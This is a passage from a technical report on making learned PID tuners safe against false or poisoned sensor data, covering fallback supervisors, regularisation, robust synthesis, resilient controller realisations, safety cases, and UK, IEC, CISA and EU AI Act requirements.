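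The supervisor reacts fastest during a test that excites the loop. Suppose the baseline is the heated pipe's response to a 10-degree setpoint change with its correct gains. The squared error, integrated over time, is about 340 degrees squared times seconds. With the tuner's unstable gains, the same test would exceed that total within ten seconds.

In quiet operation the switch comes much later. If the swings grow from 0.1 degrees, as in the earlier alarm example, the total does not reach 340 until the swings are about 5.5 degrees, about 25 seconds before they cause damage. A lower benchmark over a shorter period would trigger the switch sooner.

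The comparison also depends on the measured error, which may be false. If the thermometer sticks at 0.2 degrees below the setpoint, the integral term keeps raising the heater's output, and the water warms by about 3 degrees a minute until the heater reaches its limit. The supervisor receives only a small constant error, so the total takes more than two hours to reach 340.

Even an immediate switch to the baseline controller would not help here, because a fallback corrects only bad gains and the baseline would respond to the stuck reading in the same way. A supervisor with an independent sensor would detect the rising temperature and could then switch off the heater instead of changing the gains.

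False readings can also cause unnecessary switches. If they exaggerate the error, the supervisor switches away from good gains, and the tuner records a poor score for them. The loop remains stable if the baseline is sound, but it performs worse than it should, and the tuner may later avoid the best gains.

Even with correct readings, the switch can come too late. Once an inverted pendulum has leaned too far, no controller can recover it with a motor of limited force.

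### Penalising gains that depend too much on the data

Regularisation changes the tuning calculation itself. Besides fitting the record, the tuner has to keep some quantity small, usually the gains or another quantity that makes the result sensitive to errors. With a single gain $K$, one recorded error $e$ and one recorded command $u$, the tuner minimises

$$(u-Ke)^2+\lambda K^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad K=\frac{ue}{e^2+\lambda}.$$

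Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the true values are $u=2.5$ and $e=1$. Without a penalty, $K$ is 2.5, and a false record that halves the error doubles $K$ to 5. With $\lambda=0.25$, $K$ is 2 for the true record and 2.5 for the false one. The penalty cuts the increase caused by the false record from 100% to 25%, but the true record no longer gives the best gain.

Burbano and colleagues tested regularisation against the hidden resonances they had planted in driving controllers. They tried penalties from 0.01 to 100 and reported the lowest peak amplification for each controller.

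| Controller | Peak without regularisation | Lowest peak with regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, PID | 1.46 | 1.11 |
| Cruise control, LQR | 5.19 | 5.19 |
| Lane keeping, PID | 2.50 | 1.53 |
| Lane keeping, LQR | 1.87 | 1.00 |

The penalty helped both PID controllers but did nothing for the LQR cruise controller, which had the worst resonance. The PID and LQR penalties work differently. The PID penalty acts on the three gains, which shrink toward zero as the penalty grows. The controller then hardly responds to any data, poisoned or not. This is acceptable for controlling room temperature but not for balancing an inverted pendulum.

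For LQR, the penalty acts on intermediate quantities in the calculation. As the penalty grows, the resulting controller approaches the one an engineer would get by fitting a model to the record and then designing for that model. If the record is false, so is the model, and a controller designed for it can still have a sharp resonance.

Choosing the best of many penalties also favours the defence. Burbano and colleagues do not report how well the regularised PID controllers still followed traffic or kept to their lanes, so their low peaks may have come with considerably worse tracking.

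Sasahara had more success using the same kind of LQR penalty against changes meant to make the loop unstable. With a weak penalty, the attack destabilised the loop in all 20 trials on each of the six simulated plants. With a penalty about a hundred times stronger, it succeeded in none of the trials for the suspension and the aircraft, one in 20 each for the pendulum and the ball, and six in 20 each for the motor and the tanks. Even where no trial failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, because there were only 20 trials.

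The stronger penalty did not worsen performance in these tests. With random noise in the record, the control cost stayed within 6 percent of the ideal on every plant, and it improved for the ball and the tanks. For the pendulum, the control cost was six times the ideal with a very weak penalty but close to the ideal with a strong one. Engineers therefore have good reason to regularise even if nobody is tampering with the data.

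Sasahara also proves that the loop is stable if the true record is large enough compared with the alteration. The ratio $\mu$ between their sizes has to satisfy

$$\mu > \left(\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{2c}}-1\right)^{-1},$$

where $c$ grows with the size of the record and with how heavily the solution depends on individual data points. If $c$ is 1, the record must be about 4.5 times as large as the alteration, and if $c$ is 100, about 400 times. Regularisation helps by reducing $c$. For the test signal, $\mu$ counts the record's weakest direction, so a signal that excites the whole plant well also helps. The engineer cannot check the condition exactly, though, because it involves the true record and the size of an unknown alteration.

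### One controller for every plausible plant

Robust synthesis assumes a limit on the errors in the record. If each number may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$, many different plants could have produced the record. The method looks for one controller that works for all of them, including the true plant.

There are infinitely many such plants, so a computer cannot test them one by one. The matrix S-lemma, a theorem about quadratic inequalities, replaces all those tests with a single condition.

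Suppose a tank's level deviation changes by an unknown factor $a$ at each sample, and the record shows only that $a$ lies between 0.95 and 0.99. A proposed controller changes the factor to $a-0.5$. Two expressions describe the problem:

$$N(a)=0.02^2-(a-0.97)^2, \qquad M(a)=1-(a-0.5)^2.$$

The first is zero or positive for every plant that fits the record. The second is positive for every plant that the controller stabilises. If some number $\nu \ge 0$ makes $M(a)-\nu N(a)$ positive for every $a$, then $M$ must be positive wherever $N$ is not negative, so the controller stabilises every plant that fits. Here $\nu=2$ works, since

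$$M(a)-2N(a)=(a-0.97)^2-0.94\,(a-0.97)+0.7783,$$

which never falls below 0.55.

Checking both ends of the range would be simpler if there were only one unknown, but a model of the three connected tanks has 18, and the plants that fit the record form a curved region with no finite set of corners to check. The matrix S-lemma gives the corresponding single condition for matrices, which standard software can solve while it searches for the controller. Under mild assumptions, this condition is equivalent to the infinite list of conditions for the individual plants, so using it does not make the design more cautious than necessary.

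In an earlier step, both Sasahara and Burbano and colleagues replace the limit on each number with a limit on the combined size of all the changes, so that the theorem applies. For the tanks' record of 108 numbers, the new limit also allows a single number to be wrong by about ten times $\varepsilon$. The controller therefore has to cope with alterations that the original assumption ruled out.

Sasahara measured how much this caution reduces performance. In the table, 1.00 means the robust controller performs as well as the ideal LQR, and a dash means the program found no controller. The last column gives a size of change at which the attack destabilised all 20 loops tuned with only a weak penalty. All sizes are relative to the largest values in the record.

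| Plant | Guarantee up to 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | Successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor | 1.05 | 1.42 | – | – | 0.1% |
| Suspension | 1.01 | 1.24 | 5.62 | – | 0.01% |
| Inverted pendulum | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.38 | – | 0.1% |
| Aircraft pitch | 1.20 | 3.21 | – | – | 0.001% |
| Ball on a beam | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.86 | 0.1% |
| Three tanks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 | – | 1% |

For the motor, the pendulum and the tanks, the stability guarantee does not cover the full size of the attack. For the other three plants, the method can guarantee stability against the attack, but the control cost is about three to six times the ideal. Regularisation kept the control cost near the ideal at the same attack sizes, but without a guarantee. An ordinary industrial sensor may well have errors above 0.1 percent, so on these short records the guarantee would hardly cover normal measurement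 noise.

Burbano and colleagues use robust synthesis to keep the loop stable and limit its peak amplification. Regularisation had failed to protect the LQR cruise controller, but their plot shows that robust synthesis suppressed the resonance and kept the controller's response very close to that of the clean one. They also report that the attack caused no crashes in several simulations with this defence. They present robust synthesis only for LQR and offer regularisation for PID, so the type of controller that most plants use still lacks the stronger guarantee.

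Neither version covers changes to the plant after the engineers recorded its data. Engineers could widen the set of plausible plants to include expected wear and changes of load, but judging by the table, a wider set could quickly raise the cost or leave no solution. Sasahara's version guarantees only stability, so large temporary excursions remain possible.

### Making the controller rely less on its sensors

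The same control law can use its sensors in different ways. In *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025) rewrite a controller so that it behaves exactly as before in an undisturbed loop but responds differently to false measurements.

A tank with a simple controller shows how this is possible. Let $x$ be the level's deviation from its setpoint, $y$ the measured deviation and $\rho$ the accumulated one:

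$$x_{k+1}=0.97x_k+0.1u_k, \qquad u_k=-2y_k-0.1\rho_k, \qquad \rho_{k+1}=\rho_k+y_k.$$

Instead of $\rho$, the controller can store $q=\rho+20y$. Substituting the plant's equation gives

$$u_k=-0.1q_k, \qquad q_{k+1}=q_k+0.4y_k+2u_k.$$

If the sensor is correct and nothing disturbs the tank, both versions send the same commands. But the second version relies partly on its own past commands and the plant model. If the sensor always reads 10 centimetres too high, the first version holds the level 10 centimetres too low, while the second holds it only 4 centimetres too low.

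The second version handles real disturbances worse because it relies less on the sensor, which also weakens its response to real changes in the tank. If the tank develops a steady leak, the first version brings the level back to its setpoint. The second leaves it permanently low, by 60 percent of the drop that the leak would cause without control.

Huisman and colleagues choose between such versions by estimating the region of states into which an attacker and ordinary disturbances together could push the plant, then picking the version with the smallest region. They assume the attacker knows the plant, the controller and the detector, and can falsify chosen sensors as long as the residual stays within its limit. They demonstrate the method on a simulated four-tank process.

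The method requires an accurate linear model, known limits on disturbances and a secure link from the controller to the actuator. The sensors that the attacker cannot reach must also be enough to track any part of the plant that is unstable without control. A heated pipe with one vulnerable thermometer meets this condition because its temperature settles without control, but an inverted pendulum does not if all its sensors are vulnerable.

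This method protects the controller's calculation but not the tuner's. False measurements would still reach a connected tuner and could change the gains. Each new set of gains would need its own rewritten version of the controller, so the method is better suited to a controller that engineers tune once than to one whose gains change at every sample.

### Certifying the network's sensitivity

If the tuner stays connected, a designer can limit how far a false reading moves the gains. In the heated-pipe example, the network's sensitivity had to stay below about 29 to keep a gain margin of 2. If training ensures that each of three layers amplifies changes in its input by a factor of at most 3, the sensitivity cannot exceed 27. An error of 5 percent of the input range can then raise $K_p$ from 2.5 to at most 3.85.

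This certificate would cover every input within the error limit, including untested combinations. A literature search found no published example for a network that tunes a PID controller, so it is unknown how much such a restriction would reduce a real tuner's performance.

The permitted sensitivity also depends on the gain the network would output from correct readings. If that gain is a $K_p$ of 3.5, it can rise by only 0.43 before the margin falls below 2. The sensitivity must then stay below about 9, which allows each of the three layers a stretch of about 2.

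The assumed size of the error matters just as much. A broken or falsified sensor can be wrong by its entire range, and a sensitivity of 27 then offers no useful protection. The certificate therefore works best with fixed limits on the gains. These limits hold for errors of any size, and the certificate keeps small errors from pushing the gains all the way to them.

As the plant ages, the loop may move closer to instability even though the bound on the network still holds. If the heated pipe's gain rose by half, the highest $K_p$ with a gain margin of 2 would fall from 3.93 to 2.62, just above the normal setting of 2.5.

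## Showing that a learned tuner is safe enough to use

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The safety case for the heated pipe with fixed gains can be short. An engineer measures the plant, calculates the margins, tests how the loop responds to a few disturbances and signs the result, which stays valid until the gains or the plant change. If a tuner can change the gains, the loop may soon run on gains that the engineer never examined.

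Operators of major hazard sites in Britain have to make part of this argument in a safety report, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, assesses against published criteria. According to HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (technical aspects)*, the report should describe how the design of safety-related control systems makes them safe and reliable. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* also requires the report to show a direct link between the shutdown system and the hazard it protects against.

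### Approving gains, a range or a learning process

HSE's *Control systems* tells operators to prevent unauthorised modifications, make sure that authorised ones are well conceived, and verify afterwards that the safety functions still work. It counts parameter settings as software, so a tuner that changes the gains every 0.01 seconds makes 360,000 software modifications an hour. Nobody can review these individually, so the engineer has to approve something that changes less often.

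| | One tuned result | A range of gains | The learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The gains | The limits on the gains and on how fast they change | The learning rule, the tests and the kind of data |
| Main evidence | Origin of the tuning record, margins, a trial on the plant | Acceptable margins for every permitted combination on every plausible plant, and proof that the tuner cannot alter the limits | Proof that the process produces safe gains from any data it may receive, including false data |
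| When to approve again | After any change of gains or a significant change to the plant | When the plant leaves the range assumed in the analysis | After any change to the learning rule, the network design or the kind of data |
| What false live data can do to the gains | Nothing | Move them to the worst point in the range | Move them anywhere, unless the controller also limits them |

An engineer who approves a range of gains has to accept the worst gains in it, because false sensor data could keep the loop at those gains indefinitely. With the limits suggested earlier for the heated pipe, the safety case has to cover a $K_p$ of 3.5 and a $K_i$ of 0.3, even if the tuner rarely chooses them.

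Approving the learning process needs far more evidence. HSE lets operators claim at best $10^{-5}$ dangerous failures per hour for an ordinary control system, or about one in 11 years. If a system has run for $T$ hours without a dangerous failure, and failures occur at random at a constant rate $\lambda$, the engineer can be 95 percent confident only that

$$\lambda < \frac{3}{T}.$$

Supporting a claim of $10^{-5}$ therefore takes 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of failure-free operation. Thirty-four loops could provide it in a year if they were identical and independent. No field trial in the survey cited by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues lasted more than two years. Two failure-free years on one loop would rule out only rates above 1.5 dangerous failures a year.

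The calculation also assumes that future conditions resemble those of the trial. Someone who falsifies measurements can choose conditions that never occurred in the trial, so no amount of ordinary operation supports a claim about deliberate attacks. Limits on the gains can support such a claim because they hold even when the data is false. A designer can therefore use learning to improve performance and base the safety argument on those limits.

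### Why process plants separate shutdown from control

A process plant usually has a shutdown system as well as its everyday control system. For the heated pipe, this could be a second thermometer and a relay that cuts the heater's power at a fixed temperature. IEC 61508 is the general standard for such electrical and electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industry. HSE treats IEC 61511 as relevant good practice. BSI's *Functional safety* (2017) is the British version of the first part of IEC 61511, identical to the 2016 international edition with a 2017 amendment.

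IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels, which set how reliable a safety function must be. At level 2, for example, a shutdown function that rarely has to act may fail on at most one demand in 100.

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), an industry group's guide, lists reasons for keeping shutdown and control systems separate. Separation reduces the chance that one fault disables both. It makes the shutdown system easier to validate and to protect from intruders, and it lets engineers change the control system, which they do far more often than the shutdown system. A learned tuner makes that last reason much stronger. If control and shutdown share a processor, the engineer has to show that none of the tuner's updates can disturb the shutdown function.

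With a separate shutdown system, the safety case can tolerate some dangerous tuning, as long as it is rare. If the control loop fails dangerously at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour and the shutdown system fails on one demand in 100, both fail together about once in 1,100 years. If a bad tuner overheats the pipe once a year, that becomes once in 100 years, even with the same shutdown system. If the shutdown system has to act more than once a year, HSE no longer classes it as low-demand, so engineers have to assess it differently. Operators should therefore count how often the shutdown system acts before and after they install a tuner.

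The calculation fails if both systems use the same sensor. For example, a shutdown relay connected to the stuck thermometer described earlier would never act, however hot the water became. If the systems have separate sensors, HSE suggests comparing their measurements, which would reveal the stuck thermometer.

Even when control and shutdown use separate sensors, the sensors can share a calibration error, or an intruder could alter both through a shared engineer's workstation. Control and shutdown may also use the same valve. A tuner that keeps the valve swinging for months could wear it out, and the valve might then fail to close in an emergency. The shutdown system also does not respond to harm below its trip limit, such as an oscillation that spoils the product. Some systems, such as a drone in flight, have no safe off state.

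An operator who watches for trouble adds only modest protection. HSE assumes that, even in a well-designed system, people typically fail to act correctly on one demand in ten, and at best on one in a hundred.

### Standards and guidance for AI in control systems

HSE's guidance on control systems calls the use of a learning system for direct process control novel and requires an adequate assessment of its risks. The guidance was written when several parts of IEC 61508 were still drafts, so it is not a judgement on current neural networks. Newer documents are more specific about AI but do not yet give engineers a finished standard for certifying a tuner.

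ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. A neural tuner with a conventional shutdown system falls under the second case, so the safety function need not contain a neural network. TR 5469 is a technical report, which describes methods rather than setting requirements. The British standards catalogue still listed it as current in August 2026.

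Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification in three parts. ISO/IEC registered the first part, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance on the uses of AI that TR 5469 covers. The third part contains examples, and the comment period for a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A search found no sign that any part had been published by early October.

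The most direct advice for operators comes from CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the agency wrote with partners in the United States and six other countries. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance is voluntary.

CISA advises operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. If they choose AI, they should test it on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then on the working plant. They should limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI updates the control logic, CISA recommends safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or other points at which a person can intervene. Operators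 should also define when the plant returns to a conventional controller, keep a known good state to restore, and log the AI's inputs and outputs under its own identity.

CISA prefers arrangements that send data out of the plant network without giving an AI system permanent access to that network. Offline tuning suits this well because the records are sent out and an engineer enters the approved gains. A live tuner hosted elsewhere needs a permanent route back into the plant, but a tuner built into the controller does not.

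Under the guidance, operators should keep refining AI models with new plant data and validate them in simulation before use. A tuner that learns in service and applies each update immediately skips the validation. To do both, it would have to test new gains on a simulated plant before passing them to the loop.

CISA sets no numerical threshold for returning to conventional control, and its two worked examples concern maintenance predictions, not AI that changes a control setting. An engineer therefore has to work out the limits for a tuner from the plant.

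### When EU law covers a tuner

The EU's AI Act imposes detailed requirements on high-risk AI systems, including many used as safety components. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, changed the definition of a safety component and postponed the requirements.

A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers them. An AI system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A tuner that saves energy in an office heating loop will normally fall outside the definition, but one for a chemical reactor's cooling loop may well be covered, even if the supplier sells it only as a way to save energy. These provisions do not settle whether a tuner's failure still "endangers"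 people if a separate shutdown system would prevent the harm.

For a product, the high-risk rules apply only if the law also requires an outside assessment of it. The dates they apply from depend on where the tuner is used.

| Use of the tuner | Main rules | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a product such as a gas boiler or pressure equipment that needs outside assessment | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
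| Safety component in machinery | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027, with added AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| Performance optimisation only, where failure cannot endanger health and safety | No high-risk requirements as a safety component | – |

The July amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's direct technical requirements. The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should in principle no longer need separate conformity assessments for the AI safety component and the complete machine.

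The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It also prohibits changes to settings that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes a machine generates while learning. A tuner that learns in service and performs a safety function fits the regulation's description. It is less clear whether a frozen network does, since it adjusts the gains by a fixed rule.

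The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), writing before the amendment became law, advised manufacturers to base their risk assessments on existing technical standards and the state of science until harmonised standards appear. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly. The amendment leaves open whether retraining a tuner is such a change.

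### Approving one retuned loop

Suppose the heating elements in the pipe example have aged and now give 15 percent less power at every setting. An offline tuner analyses a new test record and estimates that the plant gain has fallen from 1 to 0.85, while the dead time is still 2 seconds and the time constant is still 10 seconds. Using the SIMC rule, it proposes raising $K_p$ from 2.5 to 2.94 and $K_i$ from 0.25 to 0.29.

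The engineer first checks who ran the test and whether the record matches a separately stored copy of the commands. If the record is accurate, an electricity meter should show the heater using 15 percent less power, and a portable thermometer should show the same smaller temperature rise as the installed one. If the power is unchanged and the portable thermometer shows the full rise, the installed thermometer is wrong, and the engineer should repair it and discard the record.

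Next, the engineer calculates the margins offline, for the plant in the record and for conditions it may face later. If the water flows more slowly, each unit of heat warms it more and the water takes longer to reach the thermometer, so the plant's gain and dead time rise. The table assumes the time constant stays at 10 seconds.

| Condition of the plant | Plant gain | Dead time | Gain margin with the proposed gains |
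|---|---|---|---|
| As in the new record | 0.85 | 2.0 s | 3.14 |
| New heating elements | 1.00 | 2.0 s | 2.67 |
| New elements, flow down by a tenth | 1.11 | 2.2 s | 2.16 |
| New elements, flow down by a third | 1.50 | 3.0 s | 1.19 |

The proposed gains remain safe if someone replaces the heating elements without retuning, or if the record was false and the heater never lost any power, but they are not safe at low flow. With new elements, the flow must stay above 87 percent of its test value to keep the margin above 2. The engineer can approve the gains on that condition, and a flow alarm should enforce it.

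The trial should take place when nobody depends on the water temperature, with the shutdown system active and an operator ready to restore the old gains. The engineer raises the setpoint by 5 degrees and watches the portable thermometer. The water should overshoot by about 0.2 degrees if the record is right, or about 0.5 degrees if the heater instead delivers full power. A rule fixed in advance could restore the old gains if the overshoot exceeds 0.4 degrees or successive swings fail to shrink.

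Rollback needs testing too. To keep the heater's power from jumping, the controller has to adjust the accumulated error when it installs the new gains, and again if it restores the old ones.

The change record should contain both sets of gains, a protected copy of the test data, the calculated margins, the trial result, the flow condition and the name of the person who approved the change. It should also list events that require a new review, such as a different pump or a replaced thermometer. An investigator who finds the loop oscillating a year later can then tell whether the gains or the plant changed.

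The engineer could also reject the proposal because the benefit is too small to justify the change. On the weakened heater, the old gains have a margin of 3.7, so the loop is already stable. The new gains would reduce the error accumulated after a lasting disturbance by only 15 percent, which may matter for a chemical process but hardly for a hand-washing supply.

### Offline tuning or live adaptation

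Offline tuning keeps false live measurements from changing the gains, and it gives a person time to check the record and test the result. It can also keep up with plants that change over weeks, such as a heat exchanger collecting dirt. An engineer can repeat the approval every month, or whenever the loop's performance declines by an agreed amount.

But fixed gains can become unsafe when the plant changes quickly. With the original heater, halving the flow in the heated pipe raises the plant's gain to 2 and its dead time to 4 seconds. The loop then becomes unstable at a $K_p$ of 1.96, so the approved setting of 2.5 is dangerous even without false data or a controller fault.

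One remedy is to use the gains for half flow all the time. The SIMC rule gives a $K_p$ of 0.63 for that condition, which also keeps the loop stable at full flow. However, the loop then corrects disturbances poorly, with four times the accumulated error of the original gains. A gain schedule based on the measured flow avoids most of that extra error, provided the controller uses the low-flow gains whenever the flow reading is missing or implausible.

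The case for live adaptation is strongest when the plant changes faster than people can retune the controller and no sensor measures the change, as when a robot picks up an unknown load. Keeping the gains fixed can then be more dangerous than adapting them. Despite the X-15's fatal accident, its pilots particularly valued adaptive control during re-entry.

Even then, the designer can approve a range of gains, limit how quickly the tuner moves within it, and provide a fallback controller that is stable across the expected changes. If no such fallback exists, as may happen with a plant that is unstable without control, the safety case depends on the tuner itself. The 34-year calculation shows how hard it would be to support that case with operating experience alone.
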